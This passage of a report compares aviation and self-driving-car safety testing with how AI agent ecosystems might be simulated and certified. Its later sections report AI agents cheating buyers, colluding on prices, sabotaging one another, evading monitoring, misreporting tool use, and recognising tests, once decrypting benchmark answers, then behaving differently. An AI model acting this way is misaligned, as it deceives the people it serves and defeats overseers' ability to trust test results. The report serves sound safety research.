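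The first correction relied on much the same assumption. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual change that described the symptoms in more detail and told pilots to follow the existing procedure. The Ethiopian crash came four months later. The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors.

### A fleet in a power cut

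On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it could go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and that the delays added to congestion.

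Waymo (2026) describes the sequence of events in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The first signals failed at about noon and caused the cars no notable trouble for hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. One car could stop several times, so some accounts of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, including one from SFCTA, the county transportation authority, overstate the number of cars. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

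A queue can grow quickly once demand exceeds capacity. Suppose ten remote workers can each answer two requests a minute. Cars hardly wait at 15 requests a minute, but at 24 the queue grows by four every minute. After half an hour, 120 cars are waiting and the newest will wait six minutes. The waiting cars also block the road, sometimes for one another. Stanford CIS points out that clearing the jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

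Testing one car at a dark junction would not reveal this problem, because a single request gets a quick answer. Waymo's published collision tests use short scenarios in which a single Waymo meets a hazard. Neither its blog post nor its filing mentions a simulation of the whole fleet in a blackout. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The rule was reasonable for each car but depended on the unstated assumption that only a few cars would need help at once.

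*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that officials identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. The city admits that it cannot fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout, but these delays are well documented.

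Problems with the hotline had already appeared on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called it five times without an effective response and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

By 30 January, Waymo had added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars ask less often. These changes address power cuts, but an earthquake could also block roads and disrupt communications. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal that regulators should demand proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. San Francisco wants emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and exercises to test them. Waymo replied to the commission that the outage raised no safety issue that needed new rules.

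### School buses and emergency scenes

American drivers must usually stop when a school bus stops and flashes its red lights, because children may cross the road. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after Texas officials reported that its cars had illegally passed stopped buses, according to CBT News. Federal investigations were still open in July 2026.

A stopped school bus is foreseeable and easy to include in a scenario library, but simulation may have missed the problem because of what it measured. A test that counts only collisions and injuries records a success when a car drives past the bus and no child happens to be crossing. Waymo has not published how it simulated school buses, so outsiders cannot tell whether it left the situation out, measured the wrong thing or modelled the bus badly.

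Crash statistics also leave out the harm that a driverless car can do to a patient elsewhere by blocking an ambulance. Driverless cars could therefore be causing serious problems of this kind despite their low crash rates.

In July 2026, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with police, firefighters and ambulances. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked crews and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation, much as happened with TCAS at Überlingen.

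NHTSA asked companies to focus on a solution and planned to meet them that month. It also began work on "behavioral competencies", meaning things every driverless car must be able to do, with tests to measure them. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. It also reports another recall of thousands of Waymos after some drove through construction zones at speed.

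A fixed test would make it harder for a company to overlook a known situation. But emergency scenes vary widely, and the people in them improvise. San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a driverless car with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's microphone, and finally move the car themselves. A simulation has to model all this, including how long the company takes to answer.

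### From incidents back to models

Aviation has an established process for using incidents to improve simulations. Transponders report many RAs to the ground, where analysts match them with radar tracks to see what each pilot did. To test the correction for the reversal fault, EUROCONTROL's team replayed four real events, including Überlingen, with the corrected software. The team then ran the software on more than 1,000 ordinary recorded encounters to check that the correction had not made anything else worse.

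The records also improved the models. Analysts used three years of airline flight data to build a pilot model in which 20 per cent of pilots do not respond and the rest respond with varying delay and strength. For their 2008 study, Chabert and Drévillon added a 2 per cent chance that a pilot does the opposite of a first "Adjust Vertical Speed" RA. At Lincoln Laboratory, Espindle and colleagues compared their encounter model with 10,702 aircraft tracks from real RAs and found a similar share of level flight in both.

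Incident monitoring also depends on someone looking for the right fault. Zeitlin and colleagues note that every monitoring programme set up to detect the reversal fault found cases of it. Without such a programme, a near-collision that ends safely may go unreported.

Records of driverless cars are less open. At a public conference in January 2026, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stopped in the blackout, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports. Waymo released the total three weeks later, but not the place or duration of each stop. Without those details, the city cannot model the fleet under stress as Waymo can. San Francisco's count comes mostly from calls to its non-emergency line, with a few from emergency calls and staff reports. The count is certainly too low, because staff were busy with the emergency.

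| Problem | What the tests got wrong | Time to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS reversal | Pilots' compliance | Nearly 16 years from the first simulation to the final European deadline |
| 737 MAX | Pilots' response to several alerts at once | About two years from the first crash to the return to service |
| San Francisco blackout | Many cars needing help together | Less than six weeks for the first changes |
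| School buses | Unknown, possibly what counted as a failure | Recall in December 2025, investigations still open in July 2026 |
| Emergency scenes | Missing situations and the effect on others | No industry-wide correction by July 2026 |

Waymo can change its whole fleet quickly because it controls the software. A change to TCAS needs an international standard, new equipment or software from several manufacturers, and a law requiring airlines to install it. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* required TCAS version 7.1 in new aircraft from March 2012 and in older ones from December 2015. In 2008, Chabert and Drévillon had called the end of 2013 late for completing the upgrade, given the risk of collision.

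Some of the delay was useful. The first correction, from 2000, would have worked in only about half the cases, because only one of the two aircraft could start a reversal. It also caused problems in one class of US encounters. Several organisations then tested its successor independently. Waymo's filing describes the company's changes after the blackout but gives no test results for them. A quick correction is better than a 16-year wait, but it needs to be tested with many cars at once, or it may repeat the original mistake.

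## Whether populations of AI agents can be modelled from records

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to act for someone. It might search for a second-hand bicycle, haggle over the price and pay. An agent ecosystem forms when many agents, often from different developers, deal with one another and with people. Agents that each work well alone might still fail together, as the driverless cars did in the San Francisco blackout. To estimate how often that would happen, engineers would need a simulation as well founded as the encounter models for aircraft.

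Those models depend on four conditions. Engineers had recordings of real flights, and sixteen measurable variables were enough to describe an encounter. Everyone agreed on what counts as a near mid-air collision. Aircraft flew similarly enough from year to year that EUROCONTROL could judge a system in 2022 mostly on traffic from 2015 and 2016. Driving meets these conditions less well. Recordings exist and a crash is fairly easy to define, but no short list of variables describes a city street, and developers keep changing the software.

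### Two simulated marketplaces

In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market with up to 100 agents acting for customers and 300 for businesses. A customer's agent might have to find a restaurant that serves a certain dish and has live music. The agents could take five actions: search, send a message, propose an order, pay and collect replies.

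The customer's benefit is the value of the order minus its price, and an order that misses any requirement has no value. The researchers set the value at twice the usual price. If a meal usually costs $12, its value is $24, so an agent that finds it for $10 gains $14 for its customer. If the customer required live music and the restaurant has none, the customer loses the $10.

When the simulator supplied the three best matches, some models came close to the highest possible total benefit. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the lists of results were longer. Going from three results to 100 cut the total benefit by 4 per cent for GPT-4o and by 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents also accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, which would reward businesses for speed rather than price or quality.

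The experiments used real language models but artificial customers, menus and prices. Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times, and no agent learned from earlier trades. They suspect their design choices partly explain why more search results did harm.

A year later, *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a longer-lasting market for second-hand goods. A hundred agents traded for 30 simulated days, with items and prices taken from 20,367 eBay listings. The researchers built three such markets, each run on a different language model, and copied each one as it stood on day 30. In each copy, they switched 20 agents to the model being tested and ran the market for another week. Those agents received ordinary instructions, tight deadlines or orders to cheat. The researchers tested five models in all three markets under each set of instructions, for a total of 45 runs.

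All five models tried to promise the same item to several buyers even under ordinary instructions. They made 71 such attempts in total, and 107 when given deadlines. Under ordinary instructions, 15 per cent of the tested sellers' agreed deals went through although the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. When the sellers were ordered to cheat, the share rose to 33 per cent, and to 55 per cent for GPT-5.4.

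The eBay data made the goods realistic, but a language model wrote the characters and histories of the buyers and sellers. Cheating was also too easy because, when a buyer inspected an item, the simulator returned the quality stored with the seller's listing instead of checking the item itself. Wang and colleagues recalculated the results, assuming that an inspection would expose the problem and the buyer would refuse. The share of deals completed under orders to cheat then fell from 83 to 56 per cent. They state that their results do not estimate fraud on a live platform.

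*Project Deal* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, came closer to real use. Anthropic let agents based on its Claude models trade the belongings of 69 employees, who then handed over the goods. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once with the same people, but only one version's deals were carried out. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when a stronger model represented the seller and for $38 when a weaker one did, with the same buyer.

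Anthropic used the extra runs to compare models, but the design could also be used to test prediction. Researchers could run the simulated versions first, publish a forecast and then open the real market. Even a good forecast would apply only to a small, friendly market of colleagues who had little reason to cheat.

Records of human trading are a poor substitute for records of trading by agents. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested language models in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices, and found that they settled less well than people do at the price that balances supply and demand. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) repeated an experiment first done with people and found that a larger share of the agents took part, but their trade was concentrated on far fewer sellers. *What Makes a Sale?* (2026) checks whether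 simulated sales follow economic principles, which is a weaker test than comparing them with real sales by agents.

### Who holds the records

The largest public record of agents talking to one another comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) analyses 2.4 million posts and 3.2 million comments that 174,458 agents wrote between January and March 2026. The data include the text and time of each post, but not the instructions owners gave their agents. Information about which model an agent runs on comes only from its profile.

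Agents also leave records when they pay through x402, a protocol for buying data and online services automatically. They pay in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and each payment appears on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million payments in 280 days on Base, one of the networks that carry them. In 21 per cent of these payments, an account paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64 per cent stayed within a group of linked accounts.

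A simulation fitted to all these payments would therefore mostly reproduce operators moving their own money. The remaining 15 per cent are hard to interpret, because the ledger does not record who controls a payment. As *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains, the request that leads to a payment also happens outside the ledger. A researcher can see that one account paid another a tenth of a cent, but not what the payer asked for or whether the payer received it.

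Coding agents have left more detailed logs. *AgentLogs* (2026) presents logs from about 50 times as many software projects as the closest earlier collection, which covered 707. But these logs mainly show an agent working for a developer, rather than agents with different owners bargaining. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) finds that public datasets also differ in format, label detail and collection method, so a modeller cannot simply pool them.

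Companies hold many of the other records. According to *AgentLogs*, Microsoft researchers studied 13.5 million conversations between users and agents but published only summary figures. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each tied to a person, post in forums, send messages and trade around the clock. The researchers found attacks there that spread from agent to agent, which testing a single agent would not have revealed. Such logs are probably the closest equivalent to radar tracks, but each company sees only its own platform, whereas an air traffic authority follows every aircraft in its airspace.

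### Conversations, groups and harm

Even with full access, a modeller would still have the problem of choosing variables. BazaarBench has 31 types of action, which a modeller could count much as the Lincoln Laboratory team counted climbs and turns. But ten of them include free text, which the platform stores without interpreting. A message such as "another buyer is coming at six" may change what the next agent does, but no numerical field records its content.

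The number of possible groups grows quickly as well. An encounter model describes two aircraft at a time, so ten types of aircraft give 55 pairings, including pairs of the same type. Agents can meet in groups of any size. Ten kinds of agent give 1,013 combinations of two or more kinds (2¹⁰ = 1,024, minus the empty combination and the ten with a single kind). If the number of agents of each kind also matters, a market of 100 agents of these ten kinds can have more than four trillion compositions.

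Engineers would not have to test every possible composition of the population, because they could draw compositions at random, as they can with driving scenarios. But they would have to draw them in realistic proportions, which again requires records.

Harm is easiest to define for a single deal. Wang and colleagues define six failures, such as selling an item the seller does not own. Inventory and transaction records are enough to show whether three of them occurred, once the failure is visible to other agents. Another language model has to judge most cases of the other three.

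Some harms to a whole market are measurable too. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents sold the same product and each tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and those without one still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. An authority could define the harm as prices that stay above the competitive level, but it would have to decide how far above and for how long, just as aviation had to set limits when it defined a near mid-air collision.

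### Behaviour that changes with the model

In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, without knowing about the others. Many sabotaged one another's work. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the 120 runs per model ended with one agent locking out the rest or with no settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. A simulation based on records of the older models would have predicted Mythos 5's behaviour very badly.

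Models also go out of use quickly. None of the models that Bansal and colleagues tested is among the five in BazaarBench a year later. Traffic can be just as unstable. Ling and colleagues found that the largest swings in x402 payments came mostly from operators switching their own campaigns on and off.

Engineers simulating AI agents can run the actual language model in the simulator and repeat the tests when a new version appears, whereas aviation engineers need an approximate model of a pilot. Using the actual model removes a large source of error, provided that every developer grants access and the simulated agents have realistic instructions and memories. It does not help if an agent recognises the test and behaves differently.

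### One market is one trial

Suppose a marketplace records a million sales and every seller delivers. If the sales are independent, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about three non-deliveries per million sales. The same record is almost no evidence about the risk of the whole market failing, such as by all the sellers' agents withdrawing at once, because a million sales in one market are only a single trial of that risk.

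The table uses the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), where n is the number of independent runs, because the approximation 3/n exceeds 100 per cent when there are only one or two runs.

| Independent runs without a market-wide failure | Upper limit on the probability per run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 (the number in each Magentic Marketplace experiment) | 45% |
| 48 (the total in BazaarBench) | 6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

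The third row overstates the evidence from BazaarBench, because its 45 continuations all began from copies of the same three markets. If only those three markets count as independent, the limit is 63 per cent, even though the 48 runs took 357,608 calls to language models.

More runs are affordable up to a point. Wang and colleagues estimate that the language model that judged their 48 runs cost about $6,500, or $135 per run. At that price, judging 3,000 runs would cost about $400,000, not including the agents' own calls. Showing that a failure occurs in fewer than one run in a million would cost about $400 million for judging alone. Engineers could save money with the staged method used for rare air collisions, restarting many runs from saved states in which the market is already in trouble. But they would have to know the stages that lead to a collapse, and the result would still apply only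 to the simulated market.

Evidence from a real market accumulates even more slowly. If the market runs for two years without a collapse, the true rate could still be as high as 3/2 collapses a year. Dividing the record into days gives 730 trials instead of two, but each covers only a day, so the upper limit per year stays the same.

Transactions within a market are also not fully independent, because agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents working on a game independently chose the same name for their copy of the code. If every pair of transactions has a correlation of ρ, n transactions estimate an average rate only as precisely as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones would. With a correlation of 0.01, a million transactions are equivalent to about 100 independent ones.

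Anthropic also had agents share a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. The agents flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second, and in one run it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. The more than two million rejections were all part of one failure of one queue, so treating each request as a separate trial would overstate the number of failures. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, because they will have different histories and developers, but still less than people do.

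### A payment protocol or a single marketplace

Modelling is much more likely to work where fixed rules limit what agents can do. A payment, for example, can be described by its payer, recipient, amount and time. Harm can also be defined. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) sets out five security properties that a correct x402 system must preserve, and an authority could add simple rules of its own, such as that one payment never buys two deliveries. Three companies process most x402 payments, so the authority could ask a few firms for the records missing from the public ledger.

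A double delivery is a failure of one payment, not of the whole market. If testers make 300,000 independent payments and none results in two deliveries, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of double deliveries is below one in 100,000. They would have to vary the conditions, because a single software fault could affect thousands of payments at once.

The operator of a single marketplace can go further and make some failures impossible. In BazaarBench, accepting an offer does not reserve the item, because Wang and colleagues modelled it on sites where people arrange sales by message. In the market run on GPT-5.5, sellers made 143 double promises that reached other agents, and 141 of these were carried through. A marketplace that locked each item after the first accepted offer would block such promises whichever model the seller used. Engineers could verify the lock by examining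 the code, and their check would remain valid when a new model was introduced. A limit on requests per minute would similarly have protected Anthropic's job queue.

These rules work only on what passes through the platform. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated but communicated through a channel that was not part of the test design. Anthropic's pricing agents needed no hidden channel to match prices, although a marketplace operator could detect the matching prices in its own records.

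For failures of individual transactions, a payment protocol or a marketplace with strict rules could therefore meet the four conditions if its operator shared complete logs and identified who controls each agent. An authority could reasonably accept simulation as part of the evidence for a safety claim about those failures. That evidence would not cover problems that spread between marketplaces through agents that trade on both.

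## Whether tests of AI agents predict their behaviour in use, and who could accept them

EUROCONTROL tested the ACAS Xa logic that aircraft would carry, which gives the same advisory for the same readings in a simulator and in flight. Other organisations could repeat the tests, and the authorities could still have refused approval. Simulated results about AI agents would need the same support, even for a payment protocol or marketplace with complete records.

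### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises a test and may act differently because of it. For example, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Collision avoidance logic such as ACAS Xa cannot detect whether the altitudes and speeds it receives came from a simulator. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that cut their emissions during official tests, but its engineers had to program them to do so, and an inspector could in principle find such a rule in the code. A language model can detect a test without such a rule because its training data include descriptions of AI tests, and a simulated customer with an oddly tidy story may be enough of a clue.

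*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The study used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each one, such as whether the conversation arose from a real need. When a test transcript was paired at random with a real one, the models rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test in 76 to 89 per cent of pairs, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models have nearly caught up with US ones at recognising when they are being tested.

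Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their figures show what models can recognise, not how often recognition changes their behaviour. Anthropic has tried to measure how often it does, using tools that read a model's internal states. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32 to 36 per cent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company does not report how those choices changed. This omission is serious because a model might behave better when it expects to be graded, or worse when it expects no real consequences.

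Experiments that vary whether the model is told it is being tested are more informative. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs on a task that gave it the opportunity. When the instructions began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share fell to 7 per cent. The previous version's share fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment used one task and took a few days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

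Researchers at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. This is compatible with peralice's finding, since the line peralice added also revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour. But because the gap can run in either direction, a tester cannot correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always worse.

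A tester also cannot rely on a model to say when it recognises a test. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deception in AI systems, found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of an alignment test in 16 per cent of samples, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop may not be an improvement, because Anthropic found that awareness in its Mythos 5 model was "not always verbalized". *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. However, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which suppressing the awareness itself made covert harmful behaviour more common.

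Evaluation awareness can reduce or remove the assurance that a clean test record gives. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 simulated sales without cheating. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on its cheating rate of one sale in 1,000. If the agent recognised 80 per cent of the sales as tests and would have behaved well in those anyway, only 600 are informative, and the limit rises to one in 200. If it recognised them all, the tests set no limit on how often it would cheat in use. Apollo drew a similar conclusion about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo said the model's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" either way about its alignment.

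### Forecasts from real conversations

Building a test from real use can make it harder to recognise as a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the team ran the same checks on real replies.

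The simulated conversations looked real. When GPT-5.2 was asked to sort transcripts, it classified as tests at least 98.9 per cent of those from conventional tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. On this and two other measures of evaluation awareness, the simulated conversations scored within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

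| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.2 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the software that ran the simulation and the software that runs ChatGPT. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So even a test of the exact model a developer will release may not cover the whole system that users get.

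Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and observed rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This figure overstates the simulation's accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would not change from GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall. The simulation was more useful when rates did change, correctly predicting the direction in 84 per cent of cases where a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. In the categories that OpenAI's older tests also covered, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 such cases and the older tests in seven.

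The team fixed its final GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. Few simulations of rare harm are checked so directly against outcomes, and a driving company could check its predicted collision rates in the same way.

### What replay leaves out

A replayed drive becomes unrealistic once the new software brakes and the recorded car behind does not react. Williams and colleagues avoid this problem by stopping after a single reply, so the user never has to respond to it. Early experiments with longer conversations did not noticeably improve their forecasts. Longer conversations may add little when testing a chatbot, but an agent that lies in its first message to a buyer may do harm only five messages later, when the buyer pays. The buyer in a marketplace is often an agent too, and its recorded messages respond to the old seller rather than the new one.

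Agents that use tools are harder to simulate. If a new model tries to delete a file, the simulation has to produce a believable result without deleting anything real. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools, working from about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using a coding agent. When the simulator had access to the original record, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, a model that had to pick the real continuation from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Without that access, it chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time. OpenAI has since used deployment simulation for GPT-6 Astra, on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports about half as many serious warnings for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

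This realism applies to one agent and its tools. A simulated marketplace would also need other companies' agents. A model built from old records to imitate those agents would have much the same weakness as the standard pilot model used in tests of collision avoidance.

Tests are also unlikely to catch very rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Ruling out a failure rate that high would take 30 million conversations without a case. Williams and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to include more of the riskier conversations, but warn that this would still miss dangers that arise only from abilities the old model lacked.

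Real use also varies between groups of users. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously evaded review or monitoring in 1.9 per cent of sessions in a public collection and in 0.0 per cent of Transluce's own sessions. The models and tasks differed, so the cause of the gap is unknown, but a forecast based on one group's records could be badly wrong for the other.

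### What a result covers after one update

If ten companies' agents trade in one marketplace, and each company changes its model, instructions or tools three times a month, the population of agents changes about once a day. TCAS version 7.0, by contrast, stayed in service for more than a decade.

Suppose also that testers have simulated all 1,013 combinations of two or more of these ten kinds of agent. When one company updates its agent, the results still apply to the 502 combinations without that agent, but no longer to the combination of all ten, which is the one actually trading. After three companies have updated their agents, the results apply to 120 combinations.

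However, not every claim depends on the agents. For example, a check on a marketplace's item lock remains valid after any change of model. Evidence about how often sellers misdescribe their goods does not carry over, because the new model may misdescribe them more or less often.

Testers can save work by running both versions of the agent in the same saved situations, as engineers do with collision avoidance systems. But the saved situations come from a market in which the old version traded. If the new version haggles more aggressively and so gets into more disputes, the test will compare how the two versions handle a dispute but won't measure the increase in disputes.

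Judging the 3,000 market runs in a full simulation would cost about $400,000, based on an estimate from BazaarBench. With daily updates, repeating the simulation after each one would cost about $12 million a month for judging alone. An authority would have to decide which changes need a full test and which need only a comparison. It would also have to limit how many small changes can accumulate without a full test, for the reason EASA gives about successive increases in an aircraft's loads.

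A version number may not identify the system that testers examined. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more during a single model's time in service than between models. OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions and made other adjustments during that time, which may explain part of the variation. A useful test record would therefore have to include the instructions and tools as well as the model. A marketplace operator could require companies to report changes to any of these, but a small company that rents its model may not know when the supplier alters it.

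### Who can repeat the tests

The best evidence about real use is private, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see the conversations its forecasts depend on. Williams and colleagues therefore tried a public substitute, 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 in a collection called WildChat. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent for guessing. So outsiders can roughly check a chatbot, but nobody has shown that a public collection would work for agents that use tools or bargain with one another.

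Some outside evaluators get access to unreleased models by agreement with the developer. METR, for example, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, and according to Anthropic, METR's findings on how much the model speeds up AI research agreed with the company's own. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. An evaluator that can decline is more credible than one that always gives its approval, but declining does not by itself stop a release.

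Outside evaluators also contribute to AI safety cases, which have the same structure as those for driverless cars. Li and colleagues describe test results as the main evidence in such cases across the industry. They want developers to report how recognisable each test is as a test, so that a reviewer can give less weight to the obvious ones. This improvement would take little effort, but the reviewer would learn only that a result may be wrong, not by how much.

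### Who could refuse approval

According to Forkast, the US government cleared GPT-5.6 for public release in June 2026 after getting access to the model under a voluntary framework. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a separate accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

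Under deadlines set on 3 December, each company has to form an internal team to monitor its models' safety and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Standards for the controls and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The auditors may therefore start work before they have a common standard to audit against. A company faces no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

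The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to assess severe risks, normally with help from independent evaluators, and to report the results to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act allows the Commission to restrict or withdraw a model, but developers do not need the Commission's approval before release. In this respect the system is closer to American self-certification of cars than to European type approval.

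None of these arrangements sets out when a simulation of many interacting agents would count as evidence. The EU code comes closest, since it lists simulations as a method developers may use and collusion between AI systems as a tendency to consider. But it has no equivalent of the credibility assessment for driving simulators, and its duties fall on the developer of each model, which leaves no one responsible for a marketplace where agents from six developers interact.

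### Whether aviation-style approval suits AI

Some people in the industry have asked for prior approval. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke licences. The case for prior approval has strengthened as developers have described the limits of their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A company under pressure to release a model is badly placed to decide how much doubt is acceptable, and an authority that can refuse approval has a way to obtain the missing records.

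In the same year, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued against licensing because they expected it to be hard to enforce as powerful models became cheaper to build, and to concentrate the market in a few companies, so that one flaw could affect far more people. Concentration would be a particular problem where many agents operate together, because agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. Another objection is technical. Aviation authorities approve equipment for a defined task, with an agreed measure of failure, and the equipment then stays the same for years. A general-purpose model changes every month and may recognise the tests it is given, so certifying it could create confidence without making anyone safer.

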